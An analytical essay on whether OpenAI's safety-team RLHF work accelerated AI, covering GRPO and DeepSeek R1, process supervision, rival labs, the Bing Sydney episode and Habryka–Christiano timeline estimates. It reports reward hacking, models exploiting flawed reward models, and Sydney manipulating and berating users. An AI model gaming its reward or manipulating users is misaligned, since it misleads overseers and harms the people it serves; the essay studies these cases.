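| Prompts | Requests from customers | Problems in mathematics, coding and logic |
| Training outputs | The model's own responses | The model's own responses, 16 per problem |
| Source of reward | A reward model fitted to labelers' rankings | Automatic checks of the answer and its format |
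| Update | PPO | GRPO, a variant of PPO |
| KL penalty | Measured from the supervised model | Measured from a reference copy, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps |

Both methods repeat a cycle of writing, scoring and updating. But R1-Zero was trained without labelers, a preference model or supervised fine-tuning.

### From PPO to GRPO

The change from one algorithm to the other began with a smaller project, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Shao, Wang and colleagues started from PPO with a KL penalty, and cited the InstructGPT paper for both. They wanted to remove PPO's value function, the network that estimates how much reward to expect. This network is usually about as large as the language model, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. Predicting the reward is also hard, because it arrives only at the end of a response and the network has to predict it from the beginning.

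Their replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same question with one another. If response i receives reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three solutions are correct, each of them gets only about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

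GRPO keeps PPO's way of limiting each update. Let w be the probability that the updated model gives a response, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing it. Leaving out the averaging over responses, GRPO maximizes

min[w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A] − β × KL

where clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a good response, the model gains nothing more once w passes 1 + ε. The last term is the KL penalty, which Shao and colleagues took out of the reward and put directly into the training objective.

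The DeepSeekMath paper applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised training on mathematics. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems.

This project still used a learned reward model, but trained it on automatic answer checks rather than people's preferences. Shao and colleagues argued that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, because these usually learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question. They designed GRPO with RLHF's reward models in mind. The algorithm doesn't require human feedback, although *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, calls it "an RLHF method".

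GRPO may have mattered more for saving computing resources than for improving results. When DeepSeek later compared it with PPO on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

### What R1-Zero learned without labelers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when it took the most common answer from 16 attempts. Its responses also grew much longer during training, and they increasingly included checks and second attempts that DeepSeek had not explicitly taught.

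DeepSeek decided against a learned reward model for reasoning because such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Stiennon and colleagues had measured this problem in 2020, when a policy's scores rose while its summaries got worse. The main departure from RLHF therefore responded to a weakness that the safety team had documented early on.

A KL penalty is also less necessary with a checker, since an answer is still correct when the text around it is strange. DeepSeek weighted the penalty at 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath. R1-Zero's writing was sometimes strange, mixing English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning.

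To turn R1-Zero into a usable product, DeepSeek returned to something close to RLHF. The full R1 model first learned from thousands of example conversations. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, checkers still scored its answers to reasoning problems, but reward models scored the helpfulness and safety of its answers to general requests. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking.

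That last stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of which answers users would prefer, from 62.1 to 87.6, but its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Preference training therefore made R1 more pleasant to use, as it had InstructGPT, while most of R1's mathematical ability came from training with the checkers.

### Human labels on reasoning steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is a more direct link between human feedback and reasoning at OpenAI. The researchers asked people to judge the individual steps of mathematical solutions, a method called process supervision. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, judges only the final answer. The paper's ten authors included Schulman, Sutskever and Leike, who headed OpenAI's alignment research. It cites the 2019 and 2020 papers on human feedback as earlier uses of reward models.

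Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Lightman and colleagues used it to train a version of GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. If one drops to 10%, the score falls to about 6%.

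To test this reward model, the researchers had another model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers. The step-trained model also did better on recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, where it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model.

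OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented process supervision as good for both safety and performance. Training on final answers can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, whereas labeling each step rewards reasoning that people endorse. Because the safer method also performed better, OpenAI said it had a "negative alignment tax", which could encourage developers to adopt it. A critic could accept this and still object that a safety method which improves mathematical reasoning is also capabilities research.

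Irving also contributed indirectly to this work. He co-wrote a 2022 DeepMind study that compared the same two kinds of supervision on grade-school mathematics and found that they led to similar final performance. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and much more human feedback.

But *Let's Verify Step by Step* did not yet produce a reasoning model. The researchers used the labels only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not train the model that wrote those solutions with reinforcement learning, though they called doing so "a natural next step".

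It is unclear whether OpenAI took that step with o1. OpenAI lists four of the ten authors, Lightman, Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Sutskever, among o1's foundational contributors. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that Lightman's team, MathGen, worked on high school competition mathematics and is now considered instrumental to the company's reasoning models. OpenAI (2024) described o1's training as large-scale reinforcement learning "to reason using chain-of-thought". The company does not appear to have said whether it used human labels on steps. Given the shared staff, OpenAI probably used what it had learned about mathematical reasoning, but that does not show it used the labels.

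Researchers outside OpenAI soon found ways to score steps without human labelers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model writes several possible endings from each step of a solution. The share that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score. Shao and colleagues built the reward model for DeepSeekMath this way. They also noted that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were wrong, even though trained annotators had made them carefully. For R1, DeepSeek dropped learned step scores as well.

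Recent work still rewards reasoning steps but questions the use of learned models to score them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit flaws in the scoring model without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a similar objection and checks steps with a program instead. Human feedback is therefore no longer essential to process supervision.

### Roots outside human feedback

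There is a good case that reasoning models descend from an older method, reinforcement learning with an automatic reward. It had produced strong players of Atari games and Go before anyone applied RLHF to a large language model. By 2016, researchers were also using it to train translation systems on automatic scores, and others later trained models to write code that passes tests. PPO was a general-purpose algorithm that OpenAI's safety researchers borrowed. Someone who had never heard of RLHF could have used reinforcement learning to train a language model on problems with known answers.

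DeepSeek's researchers described GRPO as a simplification of PPO, and cited the InstructGPT paper for their statement that PPO was widely used for language models. They cited Christiano and colleagues for RLHF. These citations show which method they started from, but not that they needed it.

The documented link between RLHF and R1 is the set of techniques for updating a language model. The reward, which made the difference in mathematics, has a separate origin. Even R1-Zero, however, may have benefited indirectly from human feedback. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages in its pretraining data, and acknowledged that its base model may have picked up knowledge from them. OpenAI had trained several of its widely used models with RLHF, but nobody has measured how much these answers contributed.

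### New ability or more reliable answers?

The credit reinforcement learning deserves for R1-Zero's gains also depends on what its base model could already do. In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the correct answer more common among a model's attempts, but did not increase the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts. They concluded that the training seemed to bring out correct responses the model could already give, without improving its fundamental capabilities.

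Yue and colleagues tested this on mathematics, code and visual problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is then far more useful, even though it can solve fewer problems.

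The results followed this pattern, with trained models doing better on one attempt and their base models overtaking them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found at least one with valid reasoning for most of the problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could add new reasoning patterns.

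One reason may be that, under GRPO's formula, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails in every attempt, so training can improve it only on problems it already solves occasionally.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested that larger-scale training or longer interaction with an environment might do better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a direct reply to theirs, argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it follows a curriculum, which generally means ordering the problems so that the model can learn from each in turn. The two claims are compatible, because a curriculum could give a model its first successes on problems it would otherwise always fail.

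DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to the base model. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve. For a user who asks a question once, though, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is a large gain in capability, even if the base model could already have produced every one of those solutions.

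## Would others have done it anyway?

The safety team's research sped up AI only to the extent that nobody else would have done the same work soon afterwards. If Google would have built its own InstructGPT in 2023, OpenAI brought the method forward by about a year, however much money the method later earned. The speedup may also differ between parts of the work. Several groups had the idea of training a text generator on human ratings by 2019, but it took longer for anyone to apply it to a very large model and show that customers liked the result.

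### Independent work on human feedback

Translation researchers came to training on human feedback independently. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg University wanted to show that a translation system could learn from real people's feedback, not just simulated feedback. In "bandit" feedback, the system receives a score for its translation but never sees the correct one, just as a slot machine player learns only what the lever they pulled pays out.

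Kreutzer and colleagues collected ratings of 800 translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward. This improved translation quality modestly, by a little over one point on BLEU, the standard automatic measure. They also found that five-point ratings were more reliable than choices between two translations, once they adjusted for how strict each rater was. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, found comparisons easier to work with.

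This work fitted a reward model to human judgments and trained a text generator on the reward model's scores. But the generator could only translate, and 800 ratings is very little feedback. A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), warned that feedback from ordinary users can be too noisy to learn from, as had happened with translation logs from an online shop. OpenAI avoided this problem by paying labelers and checking their work, which few university groups could afford on the same scale.

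The follow-up also claimed that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the preferences OpenAI used. That was too harsh, since OpenAI had published how often its labelers agreed with one another and with the researchers. The follow-up's remark that researchers had "scarcely" studied how best to learn from real human feedback matters more for whether others would have done the work anyway. It means that OpenAI did not have many competitors close behind it in late 2020.

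In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT trained chatbots for open-ended conversation. They used a fixed collection of chats between people and chatbots, and afterwards worked out several rewards from signs such as how positive a person's messages were. The chatbots trained on these rewards without talking to anyone, and the researchers then put them online to talk to people. The KL penalty in OpenAI's 2019 method came from this group's research.

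Signs of this kind are easy to collect, but they are poor substitutes for asking people which answer is better, because a long, cheerful conversation may contain nothing useful. The models were also small by later standards and could not have answered questions about law or written a computer program.

The closest match to OpenAI's work came from Florian Böhm and colleagues, most of them in Darmstadt, with funding from the German Research Foundation. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) appeared in the same month as OpenAI's first paper on human feedback for language. The researchers trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries, then used it to train a summarizer by reinforcement learning. People rated its summaries above those of a system trained on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that OpenAI also criticized.

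Böhm and colleagues cited the Heidelberg work, so university researchers were already building on one another's results. But Böhm's group learned the reward once, from a fixed set of ratings, and didn't keep asking people to rate the summarizer's new outputs. They also had no model like GPT-3. By the autumn of 2019, other researchers clearly could have developed the idea without OpenAI, but to do OpenAI's later work in its place, they would also have needed a very large language model and money to pay labelers.

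### Rival models of 2021 and 2022

Companies with large models tried other ways to make them follow instructions or hold a conversation. Google published FLAN. BigScience, an open research project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, published T0. Both relied on supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 models trained on the FLAN and T0 data performed clearly worse than InstructGPT on customers' prompts.

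Google's chatbot LaMDA came closer to OpenAI's method. Raters judged its responses for qualities such as sensibleness and safety, and Google trained the model to predict their ratings. For each message from a user, LaMDA produced several responses, discarded those with low predicted safety, and returned the highest-ranked of the rest. Its answers therefore depended on human judgments, although Google did not use reinforcement learning.

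Selection of this kind can work very well. The best version of OpenAI's WebGPT also generated many answers and picked the one its reward model scored highest. The drawback is that the system must write many answers to deliver one, whereas RLHF changes the model so that its first answer is usually good.

Two other laboratories used reinforcement learning on human preferences before ChatGPT. Anthropic described its assistant in April 2022. DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from people's preferences and from their judgments of whether it had broken rules such as a ban on giving medical advice.

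| System | Date | Method | Links to OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Announced May 2021, paper January 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, then selection by predicted human ratings | None apparent |
| FLAN | September 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on academic tasks | None apparent |
| T0 | October 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on academic tasks | None apparent |
| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | Reward model and PPO | Founders included former members of OpenAI's safety team |
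| Sparrow | September 2022 | Reward models and reinforcement learning | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI's safety team, was a senior author |

In this table, only the groups with ties to the safety teams used full RLHF, which makes the method look less inevitable than the university work alone would suggest. LaMDA makes it look more inevitable, because researchers without those ties came within one step of RLHF. They had collected human ratings, trained a model to predict them, and used the predictions to improve a chatbot's answers.

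Google had a good chatbot, LaMDA, but let the public try it only in a limited form, through an app called AI Test Kitchen that opened in August 2022. Google's reluctance to release a chatbot widely was at least part of the reason it had no popular product like ChatGPT that year.

### Habryka and Christiano on the missing laboratories

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considers the absence of other RLHF teams strong evidence that the work was not replaceable. He wrote that no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

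Habryka also recalled that before ChatGPT, in conversations over the previous two years, people working on RLHF had defended their work by saying that it made a difference and might well not happen without them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that others were about to do it. He remembered Christiano arguing that if RLHF removed a major commercial obstacle, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it, though Habryka said he might be misremembering the details.

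Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF eventually. He said doing it early was useful because researchers could then start on the next problem, and because it steered developers towards a clean method with an adjustable reward instead of a collection of improvised fixes. His team did the work before RLHF was commercially important, and he thinks others would have done it once it was. If RLHF had never caught on, he thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, "and it won't be from no one trying."

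The two and a half years of silence are weaker evidence than they look, because we would also expect them if Christiano's account is right. Few companies were selling access to language models in 2021, and a competitor first had to train a model comparable to GPT-3. Those that did had perhaps a year to work on fine-tuning before ChatGPT appeared, and they had no public evidence of how much money a good chatbot could make.

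But Christiano's account also has a gap, because when RLHF "mattered commercially" may itself depend on RLHF. If Habryka is right that RLHF made the first hugely popular chatbot possible, then without it companies would have discovered the market later, and the commercial pressure that was supposed to produce the method would also have come later.

Christiano argues that the market did not depend on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT caused such a stir because people had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thinks a chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagrees because he thinks good examples are much harder to produce and RLHF gives developers finer control over what a chatbot must not say. They disagree about timing mostly because they disagree about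 how good a chatbot trained on examples would have been.

### Would Schulman have built it?

Christiano gave John Schulman, the reinforcement learning specialist who had led the work on ChatGPT, as an example of a likely replacement. He said Schulman turned to language models because GPT-3 succeeded, and would have done so without any earlier work on RLHF. Christiano added that Schulman shared his taste in research problems, and so "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good."

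Habryka did not find Schulman a convincing example, because Schulman himself cared about safety. Habryka thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano's work and opinions had not influenced. Christiano doubted that such an argument would have stopped Schulman, because Schulman likes to make useful things.

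Schulman's later career supports Habryka's view of his motive. In August 2024 he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. About six months later he left for a new AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But he had spent the years before he left OpenAI building and improving ChatGPT, whose commercial importance was obvious after 2022, so concern for safety did not stop him from working on a successful product.

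Another weakness of the example is that Schulman worked at OpenAI among people who had already made human feedback work on summaries. Given his skills, he might have reached the same method without those colleagues, their code and their experience with labelers, but his career can't show how long that would have taken.

### What went wrong with Bing?

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT. It soon became notorious for arguing with users and for trying to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's codename for it. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and used its technology, so people wondered why the two chatbots behaved so differently.

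Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4 without RLHF and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues. Building an RLHF pipeline in the time available would have been hard, and fine-tuning is much simpler. Sydney also repeated itself the way base models do. A model that has only imitated good conversations isn't trained to recover from bad ones, so one odd reply can lead to an odder one. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this matched some of his suspicions.

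Habryka saw Sydney as a natural experiment. If Branwen was right, it showed what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". He thought Sydney was better evidence than the small gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on ordinary tasks, because many members of the public try to make a chatbot misbehave. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Sydney.

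One reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA had been trained with RLHF, and neither repeated itself as Sydney did, so supervised training on good data could evidently do better. This explanation supports Christiano's position. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but remained sceptical and suggested a bet.

Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* adds that OpenAI had shown Microsoft the model in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Sydney therefore had a stronger base model than ChatGPT, so a weak base model can't explain its behaviour.

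Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised against launching without further training. It isn't clear from the warning what kind of training the model had already received. At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, described fine-tuning the model with OpenAI's help and testing it in thousands of simulated conversations with a hostile user. She didn't mention a reward model or reinforcement learning.

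Branwen considered his theory confirmed, but Microsoft had confirmed only the part about GPT-4. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing project, wrote that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Microsoft was using RLHF within a month of the launch, as Habryka had predicted. It had also changed the prompts and limited the length of conversations, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from RLHF.

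In April 2026, Parakhin told the podcast Latent Space that his team had put a lot of work into Sydney's personality and had deliberately made the chatbot polite but "a little bit edgy", because that draws people in. He also said Microsoft had first released Sydney in India, on a model called Turing-Megatron that it had built with Nvidia, and that users there had already complained about the chatbot "gaslighting" them.

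Fortune (2023) describes an exchange from India, months before the public launch, in which an earlier version of Sydney told a user named Gupta that he was "irrelevant and doomed". It isn't clear which model was running. If Sydney was already hostile on Turing-Megatron, some of the cause was the personality Microsoft had chosen or the data it had used, not the decision to skip RLHF on GPT-4. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen an edgy personality if the company rewards it.

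Bing is therefore a poor test of how well supervised training can work. It is better evidence of what a company does in a hurry, and companies would still have been in a hurry if OpenAI's safety team had never worked on RLHF. Several might have released chatbots like Sydney, and the embarrassment would have given them a strong reason to find a better method.

### How quickly the method spread

Some groups had begun to copy RLHF shortly before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022, CarperAI, a group that grew out of the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, announced plans for an open model trained in the style of InstructGPT. In April 2023 it helped produce StableVicuna, an open chatbot trained with RLHF. Meta released Llama 2 that July, less than eight months after ChatGPT, and had collected more than a million human comparisons for the chat version.

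Meta's speed shows that a company without OpenAI's safety researchers could build a full RLHF pipeline once it wanted one. It is weaker evidence of how quickly Meta would have invented the method itself. By 2023, anyone could read how OpenAI had done it, and ChatGPT had shown that the expense was worthwhile, so Meta could avoid spending months on approaches that don't work.

The method also became simpler. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or PPO. They started from Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 formula for a perfectly trained policy, which multiplies the original model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Solving it for the reward gives

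r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + c(x)

where π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, c(x) cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and if people preferred A to B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log [π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)])

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training then makes A twice as likely as before and B half as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference between the logarithms, multiplied by β, is about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The model learns directly from each comparison, much as it would in supervised fine-tuning, without generating new responses during training.

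This removed the part of RLHF that engineers found hardest to get right. Meta used DPO instead of PPO for Llama 3 in 2024. But basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the repeated rounds of feedback on the model's new outputs that OpenAI had found valuable since the Atari experiments.

Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO to simplify RLHF, and one of their main tests used the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had released with its 2020 paper. DPO can still be read as support for Christiano, because its ingredients, the Bradley–Terry formula and the KL penalty, both came from outside OpenAI. Someone might have combined them without ever seeing PPO applied to human feedback.

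OpenAI also published code and human labels from its 2019 experiments, and later a set of comparisons from WebGPT. Many developers train models on preferences with TRL, a library that Hugging Face now maintains. TRL began in 2020 with a version of PPO modelled on the 2019 paper and its code.

OpenAI did not release the customer prompts, the labelers' rankings or the trained models behind InstructGPT. Competitors had to collect their own data or, as Stanford's Alpaca project did in March 2023, train on answers written by OpenAI's models. But they did not have to rediscover that a KL penalty keeps the text readable, or that a summarizer learns to copy its source text when labelers are careless.

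## How much sooner might powerful AI arrive because of it?

Companies such as Meta adopted RLHF within months of ChatGPT's success. It is harder to tell how much closer this brought powerful AI. In a public forum discussion in early 2023, Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate how much it had changed "timelines", the forum's word for the time left until AI systems can do most of what people can. Their numbers were guesses, but they explained them well enough for a reader to check the arithmetic.

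### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable. Many other things had affected investment, including the surprising effectiveness of transformers, Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI. If each of them got this much credit, he said, the shares would add up to far more than 100%. He thought it would make more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

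Habryka also estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that the success of particular products explained half of this variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8% to 20%. He considered that share plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

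The disagreement then shrank, because Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower kind of investment. On Habryka's definition, $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total, which Christiano was happy to accept. He also said his complaint about the shares had been partly wrong. Independent causes push investment up and down and partly cancel out, so the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

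Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, and each employee cost an average of $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment, each company could employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total workforce of only about 100,000 to 200,000. This participant guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion together. The same $10 billion would be a larger share of that smaller total, but Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a share of his own total, so it might have to shrink too.

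Christiano then guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in investment could make powerful AI arrive one or two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the rise lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated that powerful AI would arrive 8 to 16 weeks sooner. He expected much of the extra money to go directly into building general AI, whereas most AI investment pays for applications, so he counted each extra dollar as three to five ordinary ones. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically, which raises the average speedup.

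The Swiss bank UBS estimated at the start of February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka said this led him to raise his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

### What each figure measures

Christiano later estimated his own part in the history, but his estimate is not directly comparable to the other two because they don't all measure the same thing.

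| Source | Estimate | What would have to be missing from history |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | ChatGPT, with its effects on investment and competition |
| Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT |
| Christiano | A few days | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 |

The first two figures include everything that made ChatGPT popular, such as its base model and the free website. The last covers only one person's work. None of them is an estimate for the safety team's research on human feedback. Habryka's view that RLHF deserves at least half the credit would imply a speedup of at least 4 to 8 weeks, before subtracting what other groups would have done anyway.

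Christiano's "few days" is consistent with another of his guesses, that he sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during those years. Four years are 1,461 days, so 0.1% would be 1.5 days, 0.3% would be 4.4 days, and 0.5% would be 7.3 days. This doesn't show that the percentage is right. Christiano called it a wild guess, along with his impression that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. The calculation also assumes that a day gained in 2018 makes powerful AI arrive a day sooner.

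### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how such estimates depend on their assumptions:

weeks saved = duration × elasticity × rise in investment

Duration is the number of weeks for which the extra investment lasts. Elasticity is the percentage by which progress speeds up when investment rises by 1%. It is probably below 1, because new researchers partly duplicate each other's work and money can't immediately buy more chips than factories make. If investment is 5% higher for a year and the elasticity is 0.4, the result is

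52 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.04 weeks

The 0.4 is an assumption, and it happens to give a result close to Christiano's. The same formula can give Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks if each extra dollar counts as four, so that the 5% becomes 20%. Each year of extra investment would then bring powerful AI about four weeks closer, so the investment would have to last two to four years.

This estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole. The effect of the safety team's research is the estimate multiplied by RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect and by the share of RLHF's contribution that nobody else would have supplied. If both shares are 50%, 1.04 weeks becomes 0.26 weeks, or a little under two days. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

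| Input | Starting value | Range | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 52 weeks | 52 to 260 weeks | 1.8 to 9.1 days |
| Elasticity | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.9 to 3.6 days |
| Rise in investment | 5% | 2% to 25% | 0.7 to 9.1 days |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | 50% | 10% to 80% | 0.4 to 2.9 days |
| Share nobody else would have supplied | 50% | 5% to 100% | 0.2 to 3.6 days |

The ranges are guesses too. The estimated time saved by the safety team's research runs from about ten minutes, with every input at its lowest value, to almost ten months, with every input at its highest.

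The last input makes the largest proportional difference, with a high end 20 times its low end. It is also the input most likely to be close to zero, since another group might have had an equally good method ready in time.

It is also tied to duration. Suppose ChatGPT would have kept investment higher for a year, but another company would have had RLHF after six months. Then only the first six months count, which is the same as saying that nobody else would have supplied half of the contribution. The original duration drops out, and the formula becomes

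weeks saved = delay until others did it × elasticity × rise in investment × RLHF's share

At the starting values, if RLHF would otherwise have arrived three months later, OpenAI's work would bring powerful AI forward by a little under one day. If RLHF would have arrived two and a half years later, it would bring powerful AI forward by about nine days. So the disagreement over who else would have built RLHF, and when, matters more than the exact return on investment.

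Some people reject this kind of calculation. A participant in another forum discussion argued that releasing a product some number of months early brings transformative AI forward by at least as many months, because the demand and talent it attracts also arrive early. A six-month head start would then bring it forward by six months or more, whereas the formula gives a few days. But that would require nearly everything else that AI progress depends on to move forward too. Chip factories take years to build, and OpenAI had finished training its next large model before ChatGPT came out.

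### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google reacted within weeks. *The New York Times* reported at the time that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had redirected several teams to speed up AI development (City AM, *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). On 6 February, Fortune (2023) reported that the company had launched a test version of its own chatbot. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google also wanted to add generative AI within a few months to all its major services with more than a billion users. Google later merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind (Business Insider, 2024).

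This is good evidence for Habryka's claim that ChatGPT set off a race, but the race may have been about to start anyway. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in October 2025, Pichai credited OpenAI with releasing its chatbot first, even though Google had been developing similar technology, according to TelecomLive's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the launch that made the company issue* (2025). He said Google's version still had many problems, but that if OpenAI hadn't gone first, Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV quotes him.

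If Pichai is right, the race began only a few months early. With a delay of three to six months and the starting values above, the formula gives a speedup of two to four days for ChatGPT as a whole, or about one and a half to two and a half weeks if the extra investment counts five times as much. But Pichai had an obvious interest in saying that Google was close behind, and he was speaking almost three years later. Google might also have launched more cautiously if no one else had launched first.

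Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than its timing suggests, because the companies were reportedly in talks before ChatGPT launched. The investment came only weeks after the launch, and The Indian Express's *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'* lists it after earlier investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on 21 October, almost six weeks before the launch. In January, Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had been discussing the $10 billion deal for months, and that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing a funding round.

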